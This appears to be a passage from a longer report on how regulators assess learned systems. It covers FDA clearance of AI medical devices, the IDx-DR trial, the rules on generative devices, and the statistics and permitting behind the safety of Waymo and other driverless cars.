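| Premarket approval | The risk is highest | The device's own evidence, usually from clinical trials, gives that assurance | 4 (under 1%) |

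The 510(k) route is named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker chooses a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and shows that the new device has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also show that the difference raises no new kind of question about safety or effectiveness, and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

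A neural network can meet that condition. Suppose an older program marks suspicious spots on a scan using hand-written rules, and a new program does the same with a network. The main questions for both are how many real spots they miss and how many false ones they mark. The maker can answer them by running the software on several hundred scans with known answers. The FDA also expects requirements, a risk analysis and tests for the software, but nobody has to explain the values of individual weights in the network.

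A 510(k) clearance therefore means that the software performed about as well on the maker's test cases as a device the FDA had already accepted. It does not show that patients do better, because that depends on how clinicians use the output. Early mammography software, for example, passed its tests but later disappointed in use. Clearance also does not show that the predicate performed well. If each new device could be two percentage points less sensitive than the one before, sensitivity could fall from 95 per cent to 85 per cent over five generations within the rules. The FDA can prevent this by setting special controls for a type of device, such as a requirement for clinical data, which every later applicant must also meet.

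Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and publications for every AI device on the market by December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 had a link to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients first and then observes what happens. Three had been studied for their effect on outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. Lunde attributes this partly to the reliance on predicates. Most makers test their devices on stored scans instead, and few people would ask for a mortality trial of software that measures the volume of a heart chamber. Still, the figures show that the FDA was able to clear so many learned systems partly because it asked for evidence that was easy to produce.

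### Fixed models and planned changes

To bring a model to market, makers had to train it, freeze it and submit the frozen version for review. Any later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needed a new submission, and retraining a network can easily have that effect. Companies could therefore collect thousands of new scans from their customers and still hesitate to retrain on them.

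When the makers of IDx-DR, an eye-screening system, moved it to a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two, they ran a new prospective study to test the modified system. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the study, which they ran at eight primary care practices in 2023.

In April 2019 an FDA discussion paper proposed that a maker say in advance what it intended to change in a device and how it would test each change. The FDA would review that plan along with the original device. The agency acknowledged that it might need new legal powers, which Congress supplied in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans, now called predetermined change control plans, in December 2024, more than five years after the discussion paper. IntuitionLabs dates the current version of the guidance to 18 August 2025.

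A plan describes the intended changes, sets out how they will be made and tested, and assesses their risks. Suppose a company sells software that flags possible bleeding in head scans so that a radiologist reads those scans first. The company developed the software on scans from two manufacturers' machines, and its plan allows retraining on scans from other manufacturers' machines. The company must test each new version on 400 scans with bleeding that the developers have never seen, and must be 95 per cent confident that the software flags more than 90 per cent of scans with bleeding. (These figures are invented.)

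- The retrained network finds 372 of the 400 bleeds, or 93 per cent. The confidence interval starts just above 90, so if the false alarms are also within the plan's limits, the company can release the update without asking the FDA again.
- If the network had found 368, or 92 per cent, the interval would have started at about 89. The company would have had to keep the old version.
- The developers notice that the network is also very good at finding skull fractures. They may not switch this function on under the plan, however accurate it is, because it would give the device a new intended use.

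UpDoc, an app that helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, has a plan for future changes. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc lists the changes the plan allows, which include adding Spanish, changing the default blood glucose target and importing readings from other devices. Imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly. Every change must leave the dosing logic deterministic, so the company could not use the plan to replace that logic with a neural network that learns doses from patients' records.

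Change control plans replace a continuously learning system with a series of fixed versions, each with its own test. This removes much of the delay for routine retraining but doesn't help with unforeseen changes. The company also needs a supply of fresh test scans, because reusing the same 400 every month would cause the same problem that Cima and colleagues warned about in aviation.

### The trial behind IDx-DR

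IDx-DR was the first system the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. It screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina's blood vessels that can cause blindness if untreated. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR's developer wanted to offer the examination in the primary care clinics that these patients already visit.

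In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care practices between January and July 2017. The maker paid for the trial and discussed its design with the FDA, but an outside firm locked the software beforehand and prevented the maker from accessing the results. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye before took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider and more detailed pictures of the same eyes, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the system's answers.

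For 819 people there was both a grade and an answer from the system:

| Reading centre's verdict | System detected disease | System did not |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy (198 people) | 173 | 25 |
| Mild or none (621 people) | 65 | 556 |

Abràmoff and colleagues report a sensitivity of 87.2 per cent and a specificity of 90.7 per cent. They had deliberately recruited extra high-risk patients, and correcting for this raised the specificity slightly. To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75 per cent and a specificity below 77.5 per cent, and it did, comfortably. Even if the system had been wrong about all 40 people whose reference grade was missing, its sensitivity would have been 80.7 per cent.

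The system missed 25 of the 198 people it should have detected, a failure rate that would be far too high for a collision warning. But the alternative was often no examination, and in earlier studies ophthalmologists examining eyes directly had found between 33 and 73 per cent of cases by the same standard. The system also caught all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease. A false alarm led to an appointment with an eye specialist, who could correct it before anyone was treated.

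An almost identical version of the device had a sensitivity of 97 per cent on a laboratory collection of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop partly to less experienced photographers and partly to a stricter reference standard, which used pictures that the system was not given. The system does not check for other eye diseases. In the same data, it gave a negative result for six of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, whom a specialist might have sent for further tests.

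The FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, through the De Novo route in April 2018, so later devices could use it as a predicate. Two more devices for the same disease followed: EyeArt in 2020, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, and then AEYE-DS. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) tested AEYE-DS in three studies with more than 1,200 patients. There appears to be no official count of autonomous devices, and any count would depend on how "autonomous" is defined. For example, the heart-rhythm app on the Apple Watch also gives its result without a clinician, but Apple presents it as information and not as a diagnosis. On any reasonable definition, autonomous systems are a tiny part of the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices.

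Few medical tasks are as convenient to automate as screening for diabetic retinopathy, which IDx-DR does. The system has three possible outputs (disease detected, disease not detected, or image not good enough), experts already agreed on how to grade the disease, and specialists check every positive result. Its maker also accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. A company automating the diagnosis of chest pain could also choose to accept liability, but it would have none of the other advantages.

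### The European route

In the European Union, medical devices are assessed by organisations called notified bodies rather than by a central agency like the FDA. National authorities designate these bodies, and a manufacturer hires one. Some belong to the TÜV groups whose railway inspectors reviewed safe.trAIn. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management and reviews its technical and clinical evidence. If satisfied, it issues a certificate that allows the manufacturer to put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU.

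The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices into classes by risk. Makers of the lowest-risk devices may certify their own products, and many software companies did so under the previous rules. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment now generally belongs in a higher class, so a notified body must assess it. A manufacturer may use clinical data from an equivalent device, but only if it has enough access to that device's data to justify the comparison, and competitors seldom grant that access. Under 510(k), by contrast, an applicant can often use what the FDA has published about the predicate.

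European rules allow some autonomous systems. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink, which reports on chest X-rays without a radiologist when it finds nothing abnormal. It is harder to say whether Europe is stricter overall, because the EU publishes no list of AI devices like the FDA's and, for most devices, no summary of the evidence. The EU's AI Act adds requirements, but lawmakers have delayed them.

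### Generative systems

Large language models fit these arrangements badly. A trial like the one for IDx-DR works because the system gives one of a few answers for each patient, and an expert can mark each answer right or wrong. A generative system may face questions that nobody anticipated, and it can produce a different text each time. Its maker may also have built it on another company's model, which that company can change.

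The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI devices at its first meeting, in 2024, and digital mental health devices in 2025, as MedTech Dive reported. At the 2025 meeting, according to Mondaq, experts wanted a clearer distinction between products that people buy for themselves and prescription devices with clinical oversight. Some also worried about people using unregulated chatbots for mental health support.

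On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, warning in its announcement that generative devices "may introduce unique risks" (FDA, 2026). *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains the paper's main proposals. The FDA would grade the risk of each function by what the software does, from offering information to acting alone, and by how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. It would then assess the device's competence much as medical authorities assess doctors. Standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour would come first, followed by tests closer to practice, such as running the device silently alongside clinicians or having it talk to actors who play patients. Companies that supply the underlying models could give the FDA confidential information about them.

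The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises device makers, writes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has in practice been reluctant to make it. She also objects that the paper does not explain how a developer should write the requirements that pass marks are supposed to come from. The same gap held up the runway camera, and it arises here because nobody can write down a correct answer for every patient who might describe a headache.

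The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it does not consider whether the FDA has the legal authority to act on these ideas, according to the agency's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* page. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, clinicians and companies sent hundreds of comments. AI is among the FDA's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. If the work took as long as it did for change control plans, final guidance would arrive in 2032, although the agency now seems to be in more of a hurry.

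A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not authorised a generative device. But according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026), UpDoc's maker announced in June 2026 that its app was the first cleared medical software with patient-facing large language models. Both statements can be true. According to Steptoe, another law firm, the app's language model conducts the conversation, while a fixed algorithm sets the dose within a plan that the patient's doctor has defined.

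The FDA's decision summary for UpDoc, an insulin-dosing app, mentions a "Conversation Service" but no language model. It compares UpDoc with an earlier insulin-dosing system and marks clinical studies "not applicable", although the maker did test whether patients and clinicians could use the app safely. The engineers kept the generative part out of the dosing decision, where an error could hurt someone, so the FDA could assess that decision as ordinary software. A mistake in the conversation could still matter, for instance if the model misrecognized a spoken glucose reading.

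The lack of settled rules has made some companies cautious. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer who works with device makers, told MedTech Dive that many were focusing on products the FDA does not regulate because "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". The head of Aidoc, which makes radiology software, said in the same article that guidance would help but was not critical. Aidoc is one of a few companies with a breakthrough designation for a generative tool, which gives them closer contact with FDA reviewers, so it may need published guidance less than others. The FDA has admitted generative products to a pilot called TEMPO, in which companies collect data from real use without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice.

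### Simulated patients

The missing rules are not holding back systems that can't do the work. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a paper in *Science* in October on MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors who discuss a case, ask questions and order tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the scores:

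| Cases | MAI-DxO | Doctors with reference works | Doctors without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% | 22% |

On more typical cases from emergency departments, MAI-DxO scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47. The doctors were generalists working alone, and Microsoft did not test teams of specialists, who would handle many of the difficult cases in a hospital. Even so, the differences are large, and the test was harder than the multiple-choice questions used in earlier studies.

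Results from the simulation are not evidence that the system would be safe in patient care, because of how the simulation works. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version. The player sees two or three sentences about a patient and asks for more. A second language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals only what the player requests. In pilot studies, players often wanted tests that the real patient had never had. Because a reply of "not available" showed players they were on the wrong track, the researchers had the gatekeeper invent plausible results instead. A third model marks the final diagnosis. Doctors reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found none that gave the answer away.

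This method measures diagnostic reasoning carefully, but it leaves out much of what goes wrong in a clinic. The gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis, and the test results it makes up are meant to agree with the rest of the case, whereas real tests are sometimes wrong. It also answers in clear medical language, whereas a frightened patient may forget an important symptom. All 304 journal cases end in a diagnosis, so they cannot show how often the system would find a disease in someone who has none.

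Accuracy also counts all errors equally. MAI-DxO was wrong in about 50 of the difficult cases, and its safety would depend on how many of those answers would have led to harmful treatment and whether a doctor would have noticed. Even 304 cases with no dangerous answers would show only, by the rule used for failure-free hours, that such answers occur less than about 1 per cent of the time.

A defender of MAI-DxO could reply that no one runs a trial of each new doctor either. Medical authorities rely on examinations followed by years of supervised practice, and MAI-DxO has done very well in the examination. That is a good argument for letting it begin something like supervised practice. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its conclusions with those of doctors who assess the same patients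 independently. The study would test the system on real people's accounts of their symptoms, but apparently not on what happens when somebody acts on its advice. Microsoft has not said when the study will start.

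## How much evidence does a driverless car need?

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in a growing number of American cities. It never had to show the US government beforehand that its software could drive. Its cars have since built up the kind of service record that avionics makers cannot collect without permission to fly. That record is now long enough to answer some questions about safety, but not yet those about deaths.

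### Driving as proof

In 2016, two researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove themselves. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took the American death rate for 2013 as their benchmark: 32,719 deaths in nearly 3 trillion miles, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. They then asked how many miles without a death would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a car was no worse. The zero-failure rule for aircraft software gives the answer, with miles in place of hours:

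$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

Even then, the cars would only have shown that they were no worse than average. Suppose they really have 20 per cent fewer deaths than human drivers. The distance needed to show that they are better is

$$n = \lambda \left( \frac{z}{H - \lambda} \right)^2$$

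where $H$ is the human death rate, $\lambda$ is the cars' true rate, and $z$ is 1.645 for 95 per cent confidence. This comes to about 5 billion miles. Over that distance human drivers would have about 54 deaths and the cars about 43. Chance alone typically moves a count of 43 up or down by six or seven, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to rule out luck. Half the time, the cars would have slightly more deaths than expected and fail the test. To give them an 80 per cent chance of passing, Kalra and Paddock calculated 11 billion miles, and for an improvement of only 5 per cent, 215 billion.

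Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so they need less driving:

| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Failure-free miles to show a car is no worse | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles for an 80% chance of showing a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

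Google's 55 test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test-driving before launch. They suggested pilot schemes, other kinds of testing, and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

### What 271 million miles show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. It compares its crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts every crash involving one of its cars, regardless of fault.

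| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

(The crash counts follow from the reductions that Waymo publishes. The intervals follow from the counts, treating the human rates as exact.)

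The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's researchers, the most recent of which covers 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier one, covering 7.1 million miles, found an 80 per cent lower rate of crashes with injuries. The estimate has therefore hardly changed while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold and the service has spread to new cities.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has made its own comparison of driverless cars and human drivers. This is difficult mainly because companies had to report any contact at all, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the description of each driverless-car incident from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported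 it to the police. They decided that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes would have been reported. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had.

That reduction could be anywhere between about 59 and 75 per cent from sampling error alone. The judgements add uncertainty that is harder to quantify, but they would have to be badly wrong to reverse the result. If the researchers had wrongly excluded one Waymo crash for every one they counted, Waymo's rate would still be 36 per cent below the human rate.

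Waymo's cars were 91 per cent less likely than human drivers to hit the vehicle in front, but only 40 per cent less likely to be hit from behind. This fits Waymo's own figures, in which 88 of the 183 crashes with injuries were front-to-rear collisions.

### Compared with whom?

Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 71 per cent fewer in Phoenix. Its cars have similar rates in the two cities, at 0.67 and 0.56 injury crashes per million miles. The human benchmarks differ much more, at 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Dense streets produce more crashes, so a higher benchmark for San Francisco is reasonable, but the size of the reduction depends heavily on the accuracy of that benchmark. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which counts a broader class of crashes and does not weight by district, gives a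 reduction of only 35 per cent for San Francisco. Even against the Phoenix benchmark, Waymo's San Francisco cars would have 66 per cent fewer injury crashes.

Being safer than the average driver is also a weak test, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars. The age of the cars seems to matter little. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 per cent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of recent models. There are no comparable figures for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

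In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans used professional drivers as the benchmark for Waymo. They estimated that Waymo's rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths was 1.5 times that of New York's taxi and ride-hail fleet, Gothamist reported. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, objected that a single crash made up a third of the case against Waymo. In that crash, in January 2025, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles an hour hit a line of cars waiting at a red light in San Francisco and killed someone in one of them. The victim's car bumped an empty Waymo.

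Dropping this crash lowers the ratio from 1.5 to 1.0, but that would be fair only if the researchers also dropped similar crashes from the New York drivers' total. Three crashes are too few to support either side's case. The 95 per cent interval around the ratio runs from about 0.3 to 4.4, so Waymo could be three times as safe as the professional drivers or four times as dangerous. The comparison also sets Waymo's driving in other cities against human driving in New York, and in a note in Gothamist's article the researchers cite "data discrepancies" in the city's figures.

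### What the record says about deaths

Waymo has now driven almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's minimum of 275 million miles, but that minimum assumes no deaths. Counting the San Francisco crash as one death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles, and a second death would raise it to about 580 million. Including the crash is somewhat harsh on Waymo, because Kalra and Paddock's benchmark counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. But excluding it because the Waymo was blameless would be too generous, since the human figures also include blameless drivers.

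Driving these distances is now feasible. Koopman calculated in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress* that 300 million miles without a death would take about 20 years at 50,000 rides a week. Waymo now drives more than 4 million miles a week and could cover that distance in less than a year and a half. If its cars have 80 per cent fewer deaths than average, 580 million miles would be enough for a better than 80 per cent chance of showing that they are safer. Kalra and Paddock's estimates ran to centuries because they assumed a small fleet and a small improvement in safety.

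Waymo acknowledges that it has not yet driven enough miles to compare deaths alone. The steep fall in serious injuries is good evidence that deaths have fallen too, since many crashes cause both. In simulations of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But a rare fault that usually kills people would barely change the injury totals, and the published comparisons leave out freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds.

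Zipper (2026), in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, answered that we don't know. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* puts Waymo's rate of serious injuries at about a tenth of the human rate. The evidence supports The Argument on injuries in the city streets where Waymo has driven most. But Zipper is still right that we don't know whether Waymos have a lower death rate than human drivers, or whether any other company's driverless cars are safer.

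The record also combines many versions of Waymo's hardware and software. A version that stayed in use for a month would drive about 17 million miles. Human drivers would have three or four serious-injury crashes over that distance, so a month without any would be just about enough to show that the new version was no worse than they are, but it would provide almost no evidence about deaths.

### A death in which nothing broke

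A company launching a new car, or a new version of its software, needs reason to believe it is safe before these figures exist. The death of Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 helps explain why engineers have divided the task of establishing safety among several standards.

Herzberg was wheeling a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car hit her. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. Its software classified her as a vehicle, then as a bicycle, then as something else. Each time the label changed, the software disregarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted that she would walk into the car's path. The designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat, who was supposed to catch the software's mistakes, was watching a video on a phone.

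ISO 26262, first published in 2011, deals with faults such as a dead sensor or a short circuit. Engineers grade each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could avoid it. The grade determines how much work they must do to prevent the fault. In a driverless car, they can't count on a driver to avoid the harm. Following the standard perfectly would not have saved Herzberg, because the Uber car's sensors and computers were working as designed.

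ISO 21448, published in full in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault in the system. Developers identify situations that their system would handle dangerously, then redesign it or restrict its use until the known dangers are acceptable. They must also search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of, and argue that few remain undiscovered.

For example, suppose a car would mishandle a thousand different situations, each of which comes up once in 10 million miles. Together they would cause trouble about once every 10,000 miles, but a million miles of testing would uncover only about 95 of them. Fixing all 95 would make the car hardly any safer.

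The American standards organisation UL published UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, in 2020. It covers the whole safety case, listing topics that the argument must address and common mistakes by developers, and it calls for an independent assessment. It does not set a minimum level of driving performance. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on the machine-learned parts, including how to specify and check training data, much as aviation's W-shaped process does.

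These standards help a developer organise the argument that a car is safe enough, but the developer still has to decide how much evidence each claim needs. Waymo says it uses its safety case, not its crash record, to decide whether a new version is ready. Companies publish outlines of their safety cases but keep most of the evidence private, so outsiders can check the crash record much more easily than the reasoning behind a launch.

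### Aurora's launch

Aurora, an American developer of self-driving trucks, decided not to launch until its safety case was complete. It had aimed to start by the end of 2024 but postponed the launch to finish the case. In April 2025 it declared the case complete and began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the cab.

When Aurora announced the launch, its trucks had driven about 1,200 miles without a driver and about 3 million under supervision. Human drivers average 0.03 deaths over 3 million miles, so even a perfect record would have been almost no evidence about fatal crashes. Confidence had to come from simulation, track tests, backup systems and analysis of what could go wrong. Texas did not require Aurora to persuade a regulator that this evidence was enough.

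The truck maker Paccar, a supplier to Aurora, was more cautious than the state. Within weeks, it asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat because the vehicle contained prototype parts. Aurora agreed, but said the observer was not needed for safety and would not drive.

### Permission in the United States

American carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the federal standards for brakes, airbags and so on, but none of these standards measures how well software drives. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can later investigate defects and order recalls. States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California requires permits from its Department of Motor Vehicles and, for paid rides, from its utilities commission, while Arizona has asked for much less.

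Regulators who rely on stepping in later need good information about what happens on the road. The federal agency requires companies to report crashes but not mileage. Teoh and colleagues identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, but could not calculate a crash rate because Cruise's mileage was not available in a usable form. Waymo's crash rate is known because the company discloses its mileage voluntarily. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the types of crashes that driverless and human-driven cars have, which doesn't require mileage. The comparison covers every company but cannot show how often their cars crash.

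Serious incidents have affected companies' prospects more than crash rates have. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) raised the concern that public backlash after an inevitable crash might stop the whole industry. The industry continued, but Teoh and colleagues write that two crashes were enough to shut down the programmes responsible. Uber's programme ended gradually. Arizona suspended the company's testing after Herzberg's death in 2018, Uber resumed testing on a small scale in Pittsburgh that December, and it sold the business to Aurora two years later.

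Cruise's decline was faster. In August 2023, California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked but also struck her. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, so this was another hazard without a fault. It was also so rare that no plausible amount of test-driving would have revealed it.

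The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because officials had not at first seen the part of the video that showed the dragging. A regulator that has to rely on a developer's evidence cannot easily keep doing so after that. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country, and General Motors ended its funding for robotaxis in December 2024. GM cited growing competition and the cost of expansion, so the collision was probably not the only reason.

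Waymo has since met a narrower restriction. Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the DMV barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026. Three cars had driven into an active construction closure on Highway 101, after earlier incidents of the same kind, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo pointed out that nobody had crashed or been hurt at the construction site. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then withdrew from freeways in all its markets, and that it had already halted freeway rides in California once that year.

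The ban does not contradict Waymo's safety figures, which exclude freeways because its cars have driven too few miles there. The DMV had no useful crash rate for freeways, so it judged the cars by how they behaved. It could also restrict them to city streets, where the evidence is strong, without closing the service.

### Europe, Britain and China

Other governments want more before the first passenger gets in:

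| Place | What must happen before driverless service | Driverless taxis open to the public |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The maker certifies the vehicle, and some states require permits | Phoenix, 2020 |
| China | Cities grant permits in stages, from a safety driver on board to an empty car | Wuhan and Chongqing, 2022 |
| European Union | An authority approves the type of vehicle after auditing the maker and testing the system | No large service by the end of 2025 |
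| United Kingdom | The government authorises the vehicle and licenses whoever operates it | None by the end of 2025 |

The EU adopted its rules for fully automated vehicles in 2022, initially covering no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. The rules include a suggested, non-binding limit of one death per 10 million hours of driving. Demonstrating on the road that a vehicle meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death, or 750 million miles at 25 miles an hour, so applicants have to rely mostly on other evidence.

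The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than average human driving, but it is hard to test with crash rates because data on attentive drivers is missing. Waymo compares its software with an alert, unimpaired driver, but only in simulated conflicts. The government planned to have the full scheme in force in the second half of 2027, with small passenger pilots from spring 2026.

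China's national ministries started a pilot programme for automated vehicles in 2023, and in December 2025 they approved the first two models that can drive themselves in limited conditions with a person ready to take over. Some cities had already allowed driverless taxis. Baidu began charging for rides in cars with no driver in 2022, and by late 2025 it reported about 250,000 such rides a week. The UN forum that writes international vehicle rules has drafted a common regulation for automated driving systems and scheduled a vote on it for June 2026. The draft calls for an audit of the manufacturer's safety case, tests, and reporting after launch.

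Driverless taxis appeared first where companies could begin under local permits, which is consistent with the idea that requiring approval before use causes delay. But the United States and China also had the leading developers and most of the investment, and companies usually launch at home first, so Waymo might have started in Phoenix even if Europe had had no rules.

Comparisons between American states avoid some of this problem, because the company and the federal law are the same. Waymo opened in Arizona, where the rules were permissive, two years before San Francisco, as we would expect if regulation caused delay. But it opened in San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, both under California's permit system, before it started a limited service in Austin in 2024. Texas required less than California, so the size of the market seems to have mattered more than the permit requirements.

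Driverless taxis are still illegal in New York, and Waymo's permit to test with a safety driver expired in March 2026. City Journal, which defends robotaxis, attributes the ban mainly to concern about drivers' jobs. If that is right, better evidence of safety would not be enough to lift the ban.

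## Where does a learned system go when it cannot be certified?

A company that cannot get permission for a driverless car can sell similar software to drivers who agree to supervise it. Developers in other fields have turned to military customers, used their neural networks for tasks where mistakes do less damage, or offered them for purposes that no safety regulator covers. The technology is then used without the proof that certification would have required, and its safety depends heavily on who is there to deal with its mistakes.

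### Keeping the driver responsible

SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road constantly and correct any mistakes. At Level 3, the car does all the driving in stated conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person may look away, but must take over when the car alerts them to. Waymo's taxis are at Level 4, which doesn't rely on anyone taking over.

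The maker of a Level 2 system can count on the driver as a safeguard. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 miles and drivers catch 99 out of 100. A crash happens about once in a million miles. To match that at Level 3, where the driver may be looking at a phone, the software would have to make dangerous mistakes a hundred times less often, and the maker would have to show that it does.

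A Level 3 car must also keep working when its own parts fail. Under the UN's rules, it normally has to keep driving for at least ten seconds after prompting the driver to take over, and at 95 km/h it covers 264 metres in that time. If the power supply to the brakes fails during those seconds, a backup has to replace it. Mercedes-Benz told WardsAuto that upgrading its newest Level 2 system to Level 3 would mainly mean adding fully redundant steering, braking and power.

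Mercedes had already taken on this burden once. Its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, reached American customers in late 2023 and was the only "eyes-off" system in private cars in the US, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. It worked only in California and Nevada, at speeds up to about 40 mph. Carscoops reported that the limit in Germany was 95 km/h (about 59 mph).

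In early 2026 Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class. American buyers are to get a Level 2 system instead, which can change lanes and handle city traffic throughout the country. Mercedes has to prove much less about this system than it did about Drive Pilot, even though the new system does much more.

The lack of assurance only partly explains why Mercedes paused Drive Pilot. Mercedes got permission for the system, although it described state-by-state certification as complex. It also said it had reconsidered what the system was worth to customers, and TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* also cites rising costs and changes of supplier. Few people will pay much for a car that lets them read only in slow traffic on certain roads. Mercedes still plans a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 mph and is testing a Level 4 taxi in Abu Dhabi.

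### Tesla's approval in Europe

Tesla's supervised system, until recently called Full Self-Driving, is also at Level 2, though it drives in cities as well as on motorways. American customers have used it for years, because carmakers there certify their own vehicles. In Europe, Tesla needed approval first, and the UN rules for Level 2 systems did not allow everything its system does. It therefore applied under an exemption for new technology. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, says applicants for this exemption must demonstrate at least the level of safety that the existing rules provide.

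The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted a provisional approval on 10 April 2026, after more than 18 months of testing. It stressed that the car is "not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but sensors check that their eyes are on the road and their hands are free.

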